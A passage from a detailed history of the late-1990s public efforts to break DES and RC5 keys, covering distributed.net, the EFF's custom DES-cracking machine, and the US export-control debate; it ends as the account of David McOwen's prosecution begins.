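The committee that heard Freeh and Crowell was not persuaded. On 22 July 1997 its chairman, Benjamin Gilman, proposed an amendment to let the President block exports that would endanger national security, and lost by 13 votes to 22. The members then approved the bill by voice vote. The committee's record contradicts the EFF's book, which says that the committee "gutted" the bill after the briefing. The committee's report, *Security and Freedom Through Encryption (SAFE) Act* (House Committee on International Relations, 1997), cited the DESCHALL result as proof that the law was an anachronism. It noted that the break had come just as senators introduced a rival bill that would have set the limit for exports without key recovery at 56 bits.

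Other committees did rewrite the bill. Nunno records that in September the National Security Committee voted 45 to 1 to let the President set the maximum strength for exports. The Intelligence Committee went further and required that encryption products sold in the United States after January 2000 give the authorities immediate access to the readable text. The Commerce Committee rejected a similar restriction by 35 votes to 16. By the end of the month there were five versions, and the Rules Committee had to choose which, if any, the House would debate. In October its chairman, Gerald Solomon, said he strongly opposed the bill, according to Mondaq's *Rep Solomon Expresses Strong Opposition to SAFE* (1997).

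ProPublica's *Security and Freedom Through Encryption (SAFE) Act of 1997* lists 258 co-sponsors for the bill, a majority of the House's 435 members, but the bill never reached the floor.

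## distributed.net and the second DES challenge, early 1998

In October 1997, a second network of volunteers, distributed.net, found the 56-bit key to an RC5 message that RSA had published in the same January 1997 contest as its first DES message. The network stayed together, and when RSA opened a new DES contest in January 1998, distributed.net began searching eight minutes later.

The distributed.net search took about 40 days and covered 88 per cent of the keyspace, whereas DESCHALL had found its key after searching a quarter. The organisers were only partly right that their bad luck made the result more convincing.

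### From a chat room to a standing network

The 56-bit RC5 contest had the same number of possible keys as DES. A group called Genx started on it in February 1997 and was gone by the end of March. Beberg (2000), in *Geneology of some projects*, blames denial-of-service attacks (floods of traffic that stop a server from answering) between rival teams. DESCHALL's organisers had guarded against volunteers faking results, but Genx's volunteers brought down the server.

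Others wrote new servers under the name Bovine and resumed the search on 20 March. Adam Beberg, a software engineer in Chicago, met them in an internet chat room and designed a new client. By his own account in *Cosm History (short version)*, he founded distributed.net on 8 May. Jeff Lawson, a student at Harvey Mudd College in California, designed the server network. David McNett, a programmer in Birmingham, Alabama, built the statistics and became the group's spokesman. Beberg's aim was political. He told Forbes (1999) that he wanted to undermine "the government's ridiculous laws about the export of cryptographic technology". McNett talked more about showing what shared computing could do.

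On 19 October a PC at the Vrije Universiteit in Brussels found the RC5 key. Beberg, Lawson and McNett (1997) announced in *The unknown message is* that the volunteers had by then tested 34 quadrillion keys, 47 per cent of the total. The decrypted message read, "It's time to move to a longer key length." On their best day the volunteers tested 600 trillion keys, almost exactly DESCHALL's record, although RC5 is slower to test. More than 500,000 internet addresses had sent in results but, as with DESCHALL, the number of addresses is a poor measure of computing power. The data sheet in distributed.net's release, *Secure Encryption Challenged by Internet-Linked Computers* (1997), put the network's final speed at the equivalent of 14,685 Pentium Pro PCs working full time.

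The announcement gave the time as 250 days, and most later accounts repeat that figure. But the contest had been open for 264 days, and counting from the data sheet's start date of 20 March gives 213. Counting back 250 days leads to 11 February, so the organisers were probably including Genx's work.

Two rival groups, Infinite Monkeys and Cyberian, were searching for the same key and offered the finder much more money. Wayner (1997), in *Cracked Code Reveals Security Limits*, reported that Infinite Monkeys promised $8,000 of the $10,000 prize and Cyberian $5,000, while distributed.net promised $1,000 and pledged $8,000 to Project Gutenberg. Infinite Monkeys started after distributed.net had covered a fifth of the keyspace, and tested less than 2 per cent. McNett's explanation was that anyone who understood the odds knew they would not win, whereas every volunteer slightly improved the charity's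 chances. Jo Hermans, the winning team's leader, gave a simpler reason for choosing distributed.net, that it had been first.

distributed.net differed from DESCHALL mainly in outliving its contest. DESCHALL's client and single server handled only DES keys. After October distributed.net moved its volunteers on to a 64-bit RC5 key, which kept their machines connected while RSA prepared the next DES contest. Volunteers meanwhile installed new clients that could search for either kind of key. The Amiga RC5 Team's *Amiga full steam ahead in DES II challenge* describes such "hybrid clients" even for the Amiga, a home computer whose makers had largely abandoned it. On 13 January the servers switched from RC5 blocks to DES blocks, and the machines' owners did not have to do anything or even know about it.

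This was less general than Beberg had hoped. He had wanted a framework for any large computation, and the group talked of chess and the human genome. Wayner pointed out that chess would be harder because if one machine discovers that a pawn move is the only way to avoid checkmate, the others waste time on knight and bishop moves until somebody redirects them. Key search does not have this problem, and in early 1998 the supposedly general client was two key-search programs in one package. Beberg left in April 1999 to build the broader system elsewhere.

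### A prize that shrank with time

RSA announced the second challenge on 17 December 1997. It would hold a new contest every 13 January and 13 July, each with a message encrypted under a random DES key. The contest software would destroy the key after using it, so RSA's staff would not know it. As before, contestants would know the opening words of the message.

The prize now depended on speed, measured against the previous winner's time. According to *DES Challenge II* (McLellan, 1997), RSA would pay $10,000 for a key found within 25 per cent of that time, $5,000 within 50 per cent, $1,000 within 75 per cent and nothing after that. For the first contest under these rules, RSA set the previous time at 90 days, which put the three deadlines at 22.5, 45 and 67.5 days.

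The 90 days puzzled people because the first DES contest had lasted 140. Burt Kaliski of RSA explained to McLellan that DESCHALL had grown so much during the contest that it would have finished far sooner if all its participants had been there from the start. He was right, and 90 days was generous, since at its best daily rate DESCHALL would have needed 60 days on average.

RSA also wanted to show that DES was weak. McLellan complained that many people in industry took "140 days and X-thousand machines" as proof that DES was sound. He thought cracking DES faster each time would do more political damage than breaking a longer RC5 key. Trei, who had proposed the original contest, calculated that the three largest efforts of 1997 could have found a DES key every 25 days if they had pooled their machines and used their best software. That implies about 17 billion keys a second.

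Something like this pooling then happened. *DES 2 challenge* (Elznic, 1998) quotes a message Trei wrote three days before the start, in which he said he knew of only one organised group planning to take part. The pooling avoided most of the duplicated work seen in 1997.

### The search, and how long it took

The contest opened at 9:00 a.m. Pacific time on 13 January 1998, and distributed.net started at 9:08. On 23 February a volunteer's machine found the key. The decrypted message read, "Many hands make light work." In *The secret message is*, McNett (1998) reported that volunteers had tested about 63.7 quadrillion keys, or 88.4 per cent of the keyspace, with a peak rate of 34.4 billion keys a second. The volunteer whose machine found the key asked to stay anonymous, and McNett asked the mailing list not to guess who it was.

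McNett's figures are inconsistent. The table gives a peak of 5.5 million blocks a day and a block size of 2^30 keys, which works out to 69 billion keys a second, twice the stated peak. The stated peak is almost certainly right, because McNett also forecast that the network at its current size would need just under 29 days to try every key, or about 29 billion keys a second.

The other slip concerns the finishing time, 02:26 on 23 February, which the text gives in GMT and the table in Pacific time. The search therefore lasted either 40.4 or 40.7 days. Forbes rounded this to 40, but other sources disagree:

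- The Electronic Frontier Foundation (1999) called it a 41-day effort, which is what subtracting 13 January from 23 February gives.
- McNett wrote of 39 days. Nothing in his timetable produces that number, though it is the count of full days between 13 January and 22 February, the date in America if the GMT time is right.
- Clayton gives 38.89 days, which would put the start a day and a half after the contest opened.

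The choice made no difference to the prize, since all of these fall in the $5,000 band, but it does affect the average speed. Clayton's figure of 18.95 billion keys a second is about 4 per cent too high. The dates in the announcement give about 18.2 billion.

| Search | Share of keys tried | Average speed (keys a second) | Peak speed (keys a second) | Whole keyspace at peak speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
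| DESCHALL, 1997 | 24.6% | 2.1 billion | 7 billion | 120 days |
| distributed.net, 56-bit RC5, 1997 | 47% | 1.8 billion | 7 billion | 120 days |
| distributed.net, DES, 1998 | 88.4% | 18.2 billion | 34.4 billion | 24 days |

(The averages for 1997 run from mid-March for DESCHALL and from 20 March for RC5.)

The table also shows the advantage of a standing network. In both 1997 searches, the average speed was under a third of the peak because the groups spent weeks recruiting. In 1998, the average was over half the peak.

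### What luck did to the timings

On average, distributed.net searched almost nine times as fast as DESCHALL, but it finished only 2.4 times sooner, in 40 days against DESCHALL's 96 days of serious searching. Most people compared the times, which badly understates the gain in speed, because DESCHALL found its key after searching 24.6 per cent of the keyspace and distributed.net had to search 88.4 per cent. Neither result was freakish. Since the key is equally likely to be anywhere, a search needs 24.6 per cent of the keyspace or less about one time in four, and 88.4 per cent or more about one time in nine.

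If distributed.net had found the key after searching the same share of the keyspace as DESCHALL, it would have taken about 11 days at its average speed, and somewhat longer in practice because it was slower at the beginning. If DESCHALL had needed to search as large a share as distributed.net did, it would have run for another 76 days at its best rate, into September 1997, and the House committee could not have cited its success in July, as it did.

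Each winner's time set the deadlines for the next contest, so the volunteers' bad luck in February made the top prize in July easier to win. Because they took 40 days, the July deadline for the $10,000 prize was a quarter of that, or ten days. If they had found the key on day 11, the deadline would have been under three days.

McNett wrote that the earlier wins had been fortunate. That was fair for DESCHALL but not for RC5, where the volunteers searched 47 per cent of the keys, close to the expected 50. In the five contests from the 40-bit key onwards, the shares searched were roughly 32, 57.6, 24.6, 47 and 88.4 per cent, an average of 49.9. Five searches are too few for such close agreement to mean much, but there is no sign in them that the volunteers were luckier than expected.

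Wayner, writing after the RC5 win, suggested that a company hiding its earnings for 24 hours could feel secure behind a 56-bit key. He was treating the 250 days that search took as guaranteed protection. The network that had just won had about one chance in 120 of finding such a key on the first day of a search. At the network's peak speed in February 1998, the chance was one in 24, a risk few finance directors would accept.

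### Whether a near-complete sweep proves more

To McNett, the 88 per cent proved that "blind luck need not be a factor" in brute force. He wrote that the volunteers were "an unstoppable force" even when the law of averages went against them.

Mathematically, this was not new. An exhaustive search takes at most twice the average time, and DESCHALL's published speed had already put a limit on how long an unlucky search could take. The number of keys tested per second shows that DES is weak, and that rate can be measured equally well whether the key is found early or late.

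The point at which a key turns up does not show whether the volunteers' count of tested keys is accurate, so a long search is no stricter a test of their bookkeeping than a short one. Suppose that, through bugs or cheating, they had tested only nine in ten of the keys they reported. The chance of finding the key in any given hundredth of the keyspace would drop from 1 per cent to 0.9 per cent, in the 25th hundredth as in the 89th. A search that reported 100 per cent with no key would have shown that the count was wrong, and McNett admitted to "a sigh of relief" when this one ended.

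Anyone could check that the published key decrypted the message, and RSA's clock showed that volunteers had taken 40 days to find it. The count of 63.7 quadrillion keys came from distributed.net's own servers, and outsiders could not check it. A sceptic who accepted only what he could verify would have found a lucky 11-day search more alarming than the 40-day one.

The sweep was better evidence on the narrower point that volunteers would persist through an unlucky search, as they did in February 1998. After DESCHALL, a defender of DES could say that the volunteers had been lucky and that a longer search might drag on until people lost interest. The worst case is also easier to explain to a legislator than a probability distribution. If the key had been the last one, the network would have needed only about three more days at its closing speed and would still have met the 45-day deadline for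 the $5,000.

McNett forecast that a full sweep in July would take 29 days if nobody new joined, but thought it unlikely that nobody would. On the eve of that contest, Trei expected distributed.net to reach about 86 billion keys a second (*$10k DES Challenge starting!*, 1998). At that speed, searching the whole keyspace takes 9.7 days, just inside the ten-day limit for the $10,000. The volunteers could therefore have won the full prize even if the correct key was the last one they tried, provided that nobody else found it first.

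## The EFF's purpose-built machine, alone and with the volunteers, 1998–1999

On 15 July 1998, 56 hours after the contest opened, a machine that the EFF had commissioned found the key first and won the $10,000. It held about 1,700 custom chips built only to test DES keys, and it cost less than $250,000. Six months later the EFF linked the machine to distributed.net, and together they found the next key in 22 hours and 15 minutes.

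The January search gives the most direct comparison of the two methods, because the volunteers and the machine worked on the same problem on the same day. The volunteers' nearly 100,000 PCs together tested keys about 1.75 times as fast as the EFF's machine.

### Why the EFF built a machine

The EFF had seen two kinds of evidence fail to discredit DES. EFF staff wrote in their book *Cracking DES* that Wiener's 1993 design should have settled the argument, but people kept installing DES and members of Congress kept accepting officials' assurances about it. DESCHALL then found a key in public, and officials cited the size of the effort as proof that DES was strong.

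A working machine would be harder to dismiss than a paper, and it would avoid the problem of secrecy. Engineers who knew what the government could do feared prosecution if they talked, and outsiders were reluctant to publish guesses that might be wrong. A private group that built its own machine would have no secrets to keep, so it could show the machine to sceptics and publish the design for other engineers to copy.

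The EFF also objected to the deal that let companies sell DES abroad if they promised key recovery. If the government privately knew that DES was weak, it was giving up very little in return.

By its own account, the EFF signed the contract for the machine's chips in September 1997, about eight months into the work, so the project must have started around January, before DESCHALL began. The EFF usually presented the machine as its answer to the testimony that Freeh and Crowell gave in June 1997. That testimony may have helped to justify the expense, but it can't have been the original reason for the project.

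### From off-the-shelf chips to custom ones

The EFF first planned to search for keys without designing its own chip. Chip makers test new designs on large machines full of FPGAs, the configurable chips that Blaze and colleagues had considered in 1996, and the EFF hoped to program one of these machines for the search. It never got access to one. The approach would have been expensive anyway. A study by Ian Goldberg and David Wagner, which Clayton summarises, found that $45,000 of FPGAs would find one DES key a year.

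The EFF turned instead to Paul Kocher, whose company, Cryptography Research, had worked with engineers who could make custom chips cheaply in batches of a few thousand. Together with chip designers at Advanced Wireless Technologies, they worked out that about $200,000 would pay for a machine that found a key in less than a week on average. It would find about 80 keys a year, and its parts would cost about $1,600 for each of those keys, less than a twenty-fifth of the FPGA figure.

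### How the chips tested keys

The basic part of the machine was the search unit, a small circuit that holds a key and two 64-bit blocks of ciphertext. It decrypts the first block and looks at the result. If the result cannot be the plaintext, the unit adds one to the key and tries again. Each decryption takes 16 ticks of the chip's clock, and the clock ran at 40 MHz, or 40 million ticks a second:

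40,000,000 / 16 = 2,500,000 keys a second

One search unit was only about two and a half times as fast as a 200 MHz Pentium running DESCHALL's client. The machine was fast because it had tens of thousands of these units.

| Part | Made up of | Keys a second | Average time to find a key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search unit | one DES circuit | 2.5 million | 457 years |
| Chip | 24 search units | 60 million | 19 years |
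| Board | 64 chips | 3.84 billion | 109 days |
| Machine as planned | 24 boards | 92.16 billion | 4.5 days |

Each chip has 24 units that each take 16 ticks to test a key, so the chip tests one and a half keys per tick. Trei estimated that by July 1998 the fastest programs for ordinary computers needed fewer than 100 ticks per key. A 300 MHz PC running such a program would test a little over 3 million keys a second, so one EFF chip did the work of nearly twenty such PCs with a clock less than a seventh as fast.

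The designers kept the search unit small by having it count through only the last 32 bits of the key. It tried every value of those bits in 1,718 seconds, just under half an hour, and then an ordinary PC gave it a new value for the other 24 bits. As with DESCHALL's half-hour blocks, this let one small computer direct the whole search. With 36,864 search units, the EFF's PC had to hand out about 21 new blocks a second, compared with five or six for DESCHALL's server.

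### The filter

A search unit also has to recognise the right key. A circuit that compares each result with a known block of plaintext is easy to build, but the EFF wanted to attack messages whose contents it could only guess. The chips therefore needed a circuit that detects when a decryption looks like real text, and researchers had published little about how to build one.

A block decrypts to eight bytes, and each byte can have 256 values. Before a search, the PC loads every chip with a table that marks which of the 256 values are plausible. For ordinary English text the EFF's example marks 69 of them, covering letters, digits, the space and some punctuation. A wrong key produces what are in effect random bytes, so each byte has about one chance in four of passing. All eight have to pass:

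(1/4)^8 = 1/65,536

Over the whole keyspace, that would still send about a trillion wrong keys to the PC, which is far too many. When a key passes on the first block, the unit therefore uses it to decrypt the second block and applies the same test, which removes all but one in 65,536 of the remaining wrong keys. About 16.8 million of the 72 quadrillion keys would reach the PC, which could check them in a few minutes.

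A unit that finds a plausible key stops until the PC has read the key and restarted it, so false alarms waste time. Kocher calculated the time lost for a message whose characters all came from a set of 55. If the PC checked every unit once a second, the units would together spend 103 hours waiting, out of about 4 million hours of searching.

In RSA's contests the table could be much stricter, because contestants knew the opening words of the message. A known block contains at most eight different byte values, so a wrong key passes only about once in a trillion tries. The table ignores byte order, so a filter set to look for "hello th" would also let through "tholo tt". The PC then compares the result with the known text and rejects the false match.

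The filter also answered most of the critics' objection that RSA had made the 1997 contests too easy by giving away part of the plaintext. Bruce Schneier, who wrote *Applied Cryptography*, gave the machine test problems, and it found the keys to encrypted files from Microsoft Word, Excel, and the e-mail program Eudora. The EFF's team knew only which program had created each file, according to the EFF's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) About the Electronic Frontier Foundation's "DES Cracker" Machine* (1998).

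### A test that nobody could rig

The one weakness of a key-search contest as proof is that somebody chose the key. RSA said its software destroyed each key after use, but outsiders had to take the company's word for it.

In June 1997 Matt Blaze asked for a DES key that encrypts a block of eight identical bytes to another block of eight identical bytes. He did not know the answer himself. For any particular ciphertext block of this kind, each key has one chance in 2^56 of decrypting it to a suitable plaintext, so a search of the whole keyspace would find about one answer on average and might find none. The only known way to solve the problem was to try an enormous number of keys.

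Before it entered RSA's contest, the machine found a key, 0E 32 92 32 EA 6D 0D 73 in hexadecimal, that turns a block made entirely of the byte 87 into a block of zeros. Kocher's team had added a small circuit to each search unit to look for such a key. Anyone with a DES program can confirm the result in a moment. It is better evidence of a real search than the RSA prize, because nobody could have leaked the answer.

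### What it cost, and how many chips it had

The EFF budgeted about $210,000 for the project. Labour to design, assemble and test the machine took $80,000, and materials, including the chips, boards, power supplies, cooling and PC, took $130,000. Fewer than ten people worked on it, none full time, and volunteers wrote the control software in about a month. The team housed the boards in old Sun workstation cabinets because these supplied plenty of power and cooling.

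In the dispute of 1996, the anonymous paper attributed to the NSA had put research and development for a first machine at about $10 million. The EFF paid less than a hundredth of that. The paper had also put the typical cost of a custom chip at $1,000, while the EFF's whole materials budget, including boards and power supplies, came to about $85 for each chip it planned to use. The comparison somewhat understates the EFF's costs, because part of its labour was free. But the unpaid work would have to be worth more than a hundred times the paid work to bring the total up to the paper's estimate.

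Accounts differ on how many chips the machine had. The book gives 1,536, on 24 boards, but the EFF printed it before anyone had assembled the full machine. The team started the July contest with 26 boards and added another on the last day, so at 64 chips to a board, the machine had 1,728 chips when it found the key. The usual figure today is 1,856, which is what 29 boards would hold. Rambus' *Record Breaking DES Key Search Completed*, the designers' page about the project, gives 27 boards in the text and 29 in a photograph's caption. The simplest explanation is that the team owned 29 boards and was running 27 of them when it won.

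Only 37,050 of the 41,472 search units on the machine's 27 boards worked, or 89 per cent. The last board contributed only 1,182 of its 1,536. The EFF blamed faults in its first batch of chips, and warned that they could make the machine up to three times slower on some problems. The software skipped the bad units, and three extra boards brought the number of working units to slightly more than the 36,864 originally planned.

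### Fifty-six hours in July 1998

RSA released the message at 9:00 a.m. on Monday 13 July. The distributed.net volunteers were searching too. Two days before the release, Green (1998) had appealed for more volunteers in *Time for another DES crack* and predicted that the search would probably take three weeks or less. According to Tech Monitor, the network had hardly begun handing out its software when the EFF announced on Wednesday night that it had the answer.

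The EFF's team stopped the machine for a few minutes on Tuesday night to improve the software, and again on Wednesday to add the last board. At 5:03 that afternoon it found the key. The message read, "It's time for those 128-, 192-, and 256-bit keys." The machine had tested 17,902,806,669,197,312 keys, or 24.8 per cent of the keyspace, almost the same share as DESCHALL had searched. It averaged 88.8 billion keys a second and was running at 92.6 billion when it found the key.

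Because the design was public, outsiders could check whether the EFF's count was plausible. At the start 35,868 search units were running, and at 2.5 million keys a second each they would have covered 18.1 quadrillion keys in 56 hours. The reported total is about 1 per cent lower, as one would expect from two short stops and a few false alarms. The final speed of 92.6 billion keys a second equals 37,050 units times 2.5 million, so the team evidently calculated it rather than measured it.

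At full speed the machine would have tried every key in nine days, so it was certain to win the full prize, which had a ten-day limit, as long as it kept running and nobody beat it. The race with the volunteers was probably closer than it looks from the result. Trei had expected distributed.net to reach 86 billion keys a second. If he was right, the two sides were almost evenly matched and the EFF was lucky to win so quickly.

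Verser, who had led DESCHALL, told the Associated Press that he had expected somebody to crack DES soon but had "no idea it would be this quick". He thought such a machine was within the reach of organised crime. In the same report, CBS News' *Secret Code Quickly Cracked*, Kawika Daguio of the American Bankers Association called the result "not devastating" in substance, since banks had other protections and some already used triple DES. But he said that chief executives across the country were calling their security officers, and he was disturbed that anyone would attack a standard so many people relied on. *NIST Credits Deep Crack* (Young, 1999) notes that within six months the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the former NBS, was citing the $250,000 machine as a reason to stop supporting DES for many uses.

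Schneier said in the EFF press release that cryptographers had known for years that somebody could build such a machine. The new development was that a small group had done it cheaply, with off-the-shelf technology and little engineering, while the Justice Department and the FBI were denying that it was possible. The EFF itself said that the design was not revolutionary and that somebody could have built a slower or more expensive version five or ten years earlier.

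### A book designed for scanning

The EFF wanted other people to be able to reproduce the machine, so it had to publish the chip design and the software. Both contained working DES code, which the export rules exempted only in print. The EFF believed that posting the code on the web, or even e-mailing it to a colleague abroad, would be a crime, and it was sponsoring a lawsuit against the rules at the time. It said officials exempted print because judges understand books, and officials did not want to defend a ban on one in court.

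The EFF therefore published everything on paper, in a book that went on sale the week of the contest with the words "Scan this book" on the cover. Nearly all of the book's contents were in the public domain.

The EFF printed the code so that readers could scan it back into working files. It used tools that the encryption company PGP had developed to publish its own software the same way. Scanners lose track of spaces and confuse similar characters, and a single mistake can stop a program from working. The tools printed special symbols in place of tabs and runs of spaces, and they added a checksum, a short number calculated from the text, to every line and page. If a scanned line did not match its checksum, it contained an error.

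Readers still needed a program to check the checksums, and the book printed that too. They first scanned a single page of code and corrected it by hand until it ran. That program checked a second, more thorough one, which checked the rest of the book.

Scanning the book was tedious but possible. In *README file for Cracking_DES.zip*, teun reported receiving a copy on 26 July and scanning the three chapters of code. The pages were so small that many spaces and semicolons needed correcting by hand, and the scanning software did badly on decorative lines of asterisks. In August a research group at the Catholic University of Leuven in Belgium put its own scan of the same chapters online for readers outside the United States because, according to COSIC's *EFF DES Cracker Source Code* (1998), American rules forbade the export of the electronic version.

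The EFF could not host these copies, but it could link to them because the Commerce Department had stated in writing that a link to a foreign site was not an export. The EFF's project page included the links and a warning that the code in the book contained a small but important error.

The export rules therefore delayed the electronic version by a few weeks and made a Belgian university its publisher. They protected nothing, since a foreign government could buy the book. The EFF expected some small countries and criminal groups to build machines as a result of publication, and wrote that this was not its intention. That risk was real, but withholding the design would have left DES users as the only people who did not know how cheap an attack was. Wiener's paper had already shown any competent engineer how to build a faster machine.

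### Twenty-two hours in January 1999

RSA timed its next contest for the opening of its annual conference in San Jose, California, on 18 January 1999. According to Green (1999), in *New DES contest is about to start*, an entrant had to find the key within 56 hours, the EFF's time in July, to win any prize, and within 24 hours to win the full $10,000. RSA had relaxed its formula for the full prize, because a quarter of the previous time would have been only 14 hours. Neither the machine nor the volunteers could count on finishing in a day, and this time they worked together. The machine and the volunteers' PCs both took blocks of keys from distributed.net's servers.

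The search started at 9:00 a.m. and ended at 7:15 the next morning, after 22 hours and 15 minutes. The decrypted message read, "See you in Rome (second AES conference, March 22-23, 1999)", referring to the Advanced Encryption Standard, the planned replacement for DES. *DES Cracked in 22 hrs 30 mins* (Schear, 1999) forwarded to a mailing list distributed.net's announcement that the machine had found the key and sent it to the network's servers. The announcement's writer admitted to "quite a bit of relief", since the 24-hour mark was close.

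The announcement gives the number of keys tested as 16,017,142,616,948,736, or 22.2 per cent of the keyspace. Tech Monitor reported 24 per cent, and later accounts often say "about a quarter". The 22.2 per cent figure is correct, because it matches the number of blocks tested and the average speed of 199 billion keys a second. The most-quoted speed, 245 billion keys a second, comes from the press release, EFF (1999), and is the rate at the time the key was found. John Gilmore, the EFF co-founder who led the project, said that the team had searched more than 240 billion keys every second for nearly 23 hours. That would have covered about 27 per cent of the keyspace, so he was applying the final speed to the whole search.

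### How many machines the volunteers were worth

On the day of the win, the EFF posted a note on its website saying that its machine had tested 80 million of the 220 million keys tried per second. It must have meant billions, since just four of the machine's chips could test more than 220 million keys a second. On the corrected figures, the volunteers tested 140 billion keys a second, which was 64 per cent of the total and 1.75 times the machine's rate.

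Other published figures give slightly different answers.

| Source of the figures | Whole search (billion keys a second) | Machine | Volunteers | Volunteers, counted in machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EFF's note on the day | 220 | 80 | 140 | 1.75 |
| Speed when the key was found, less the machine's top speed in July | 245 | 92.6 | 152.4 | 1.6 |
| Clayton's averages | 199 | 88.8 | 110.2 | 1.2 |

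Clayton's figure for the machine in January is its average speed from July, so it does not measure the machine's performance in the joint search. The EFF's note gives the only figure for the machine from January. Volunteers' PCs joined gradually over the first day, while the machine could run at full speed from the start, so its share of the keys tested was higher than its share of the combined speed. If it ran at 80 billion keys a second throughout, it tested about 6.4 quadrillion of the 16 quadrillion keys, or 40 per cent.

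The machine's chance of finding the key equaled its share of the search, since the key was equally likely to be in any block. Its success therefore doesn't show which side was more useful. The volunteers did most of the searching, but both sides contributed substantially. At the average speed, the joint search had about one chance in four of finishing within 24 hours, compared with about one in ten for the machine alone and about one in seven for the volunteers alone.

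According to the press release, nearly 100,000 PCs took part. Their combined 140 billion keys a second averages about 1.4 million per PC, somewhat more than a 200 MHz Pentium tested with DESCHALL's client in 1997. Programmers had made the software considerably faster since then, so the count is plausible if many of the PCs were slow or busy with other work.

### What money could buy

Once the design existed, the materials for a second machine would have cost about $130,000. The EFF could therefore have matched the whole network of nearly 100,000 PCs with roughly $230,000 of materials.

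The volunteers had one advantage: they kept getting faster at little cost to the organisers. Distributed.net's speed had roughly quadrupled in the eleven months since February 1998, when it peaked at 34 billion keys a second. Some of the gain came from new recruits and newer PCs, and some from better programs. Matthew Kwan in Australia and Andrew Meggs and others at distributed.net had doubled the speed of the first bitslicing software. The EFF could double its machine's speed only by paying for another one. That was still cheap, and one buyer could do it with a single order, whereas distributed.net had to persuade tens of thousands of people.

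Paying for a dedicated machine also made secrecy possible. A volunteer search has to publish the message it is attacking, or at least send part of it to every participant, and a stranger's PC may be the first to find the key. In the foreword to the EFF's book, Diffie (1998) observed that borrowing other people's computers is a good way to win contests but not to break codes routinely, because a code-breaker has to keep his activities secret. Burt Kaliski of RSA agreed, telling the technology reporter Chalmers that the volunteers' effort was "too visible" as an exercise in code-breaking, while the EFF had quietly built a machine that it could use hundreds of times.

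At 4.5 days a key, the machine could find about 80 keys a year, so finding hundreds would take some years. Over three years, each key would cost a little under $900, excluding electricity and repairs. That is far more than the $38 that Blaze and colleagues had estimated for custom chips in constant use, partly because the EFF had chosen a simple, slow chip that was cheap to design. Even so, $900 is little compared with the value of a bank's master key or a rival company's plans.

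The machine was a weaker answer to the FBI's complaint about kidnappings, because a wait of four and a half days would not save many hostages. Chalmers's article concluded that Freeh had been wrong and that the FBI could police DES traffic after all. The EFF estimated that about 200 times as much hardware would find a key in half an hour, and put a deliberately high upper limit of $40 million on the cost. Crowell had said that a $3 million Cray would need 7,000 years to find a 64-bit key. For the same money, fourteen copies of the EFF's machine would need under three months on average, if the cipher were as quick to test as DES. The FBI would have needed a new chip design for such a cipher, because the EFF's chips worked only on DES.

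The EFF went further and wrote that the officials must have been lying or incompetent. Its machine could not establish that, because it showed only that the FBI could have built such a machine, not whether it had. The EFF conceded in its own book that some of the testimony may have been literally true. It also guessed there that the NSA was on its fourth or fifth generation of DES machines, some of them small enough for a suitcase. This was reasonable speculation about an agency with that budget, but the EFF offered no evidence for it.

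### Whether the EFF was a citizen effort

The EFF's machine was a citizen effort in the sense that private people used it to check a government's claims without the government's help. The group had no access to secrets, and some of its staff worked unpaid. It said that tens of thousands of individuals could have afforded the same project, and it gave the results away. Readers it had never met scanned its book about the machine and put it online.

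The EFF's machine was not pooled computing, though, and most of distributed.net's volunteers could not have built it. The project needed a sponsor with $210,000, a chip designer, a factory willing to make a small batch of custom chips, and Kocher's unusual skills. An ordinary PC owner could contribute to DESCHALL in an evening by installing a program, whereas the EFF's machine needed specialists for eighteen months, and a handful of people made all the decisions.

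In July 1998, Trei wrote that DESCHALL and distributed.net had done "severe damage" and that the EFF's machine was "the fatal blow". The volunteers had made the search a public event and had led officials to quote figures for it, which gave the EFF specific claims to refute. The EFF then showed that an attack cost far less than the volunteers' effort had suggested.

Volunteers anywhere in the world could join distributed.net. The EFF hoped to let cryptographers use its machine over the internet, but warned that the export rules might force it to turn away anyone outside the United States. Foreign researchers were free to build their own machines from the book.

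## The same volunteers against 64-bit and 72-bit keys

On 22 October 1997, three days after finding the 56-bit RC5 key, distributed.net started searching for a 64-bit one. It paused that search for the DES contests and found the key in July 2002. In December 2002 it began on a 72-bit key, and by March 2026 it had tried less than a sixth of the possible keys.

### Nearly five years for a 64-bit key

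Each of these searches covers 256 times as many keys as the one before, because the key is eight bits longer. A 64-bit key has about 18.4 quintillion possible values. At the 7 billion keys a second that the network reached in October 1997, trying them all would have taken 84 years. The organisers first guessed that the search could take 100 years, according to Wired's *Codebusters Crack Encryption Key* (2002). David McNett told the magazine that they had counted on Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, to shorten the search.

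distributed.net took 1,331 days, until 14 June 2001, to search the first half of the 64-bit keyspace, at an average of 80 billion keys a second (Trei 2001, *RC5-64 attack reaches 50% mark*). Over the next 14 months it averaged 178 billion. On its best day it tested 270 billion keys a second, nearly forty times its speed in October 1997. *Distributed.net completes RC5-64 project* (2002) equates that peak to 45,998 fast new PCs. In all, 331,252 people took part at some point.

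On 14 July 2002 a 450 MHz Pentium III in Tokyo sent in the winning key, which decrypted the message to "Some things are better left unread." A faulty script on the central server failed to flag the report, so the volunteers kept searching for another 29 days, until someone noticed it on 12 August.

The official duration of 1,757 days includes this month; the search had run for 1,726 days, from 22 October 1997 to 14 July 2002, when the key turned up. The official count of 15.8 quintillion keys, or 85.5 per cent of the keyspace, probably includes the month too, which would mean the network had tested about 83 per cent by then. DESCHALL's organisers had worried that volunteers might falsely report finding nothing, but here a volunteer's machine reported correctly and the organisers' own software missed it. If nobody had checked, the network would have run through the remaining keys in about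 six more months without finding the right one.

The volunteers found a 64-bit key in less than five years, a task that William Crowell of the NSA had said would take 7,000 years. Crowell had made an arithmetic error and had assumed that the volunteers would never get any faster.

distributed.net was modest about the result. It called it "debatable" whether so long a search did much to devalue a 64-bit key, and advised against such keys only for data that would still be sensitive several years later. RSA paid the $10,000 prize. Its press release, which Trei (2002) forwarded in *Distributed Team Collaborates to Solve Secret-Key Challenge*, gave the time as "approximately four years", which is generous by about nine months.

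### The prosecution of David McOwen

Many of the machines in these searches belonged to an employer or a university, not to the person who installed the client. David McOwen maintained PCs at DeKalb Technical College, a state-run college in Georgia, and installed distributed.net's client on them in 1999 while preparing them for the year 2000. Salon's *Distributed.outrage* (2001) dates the installation to June.

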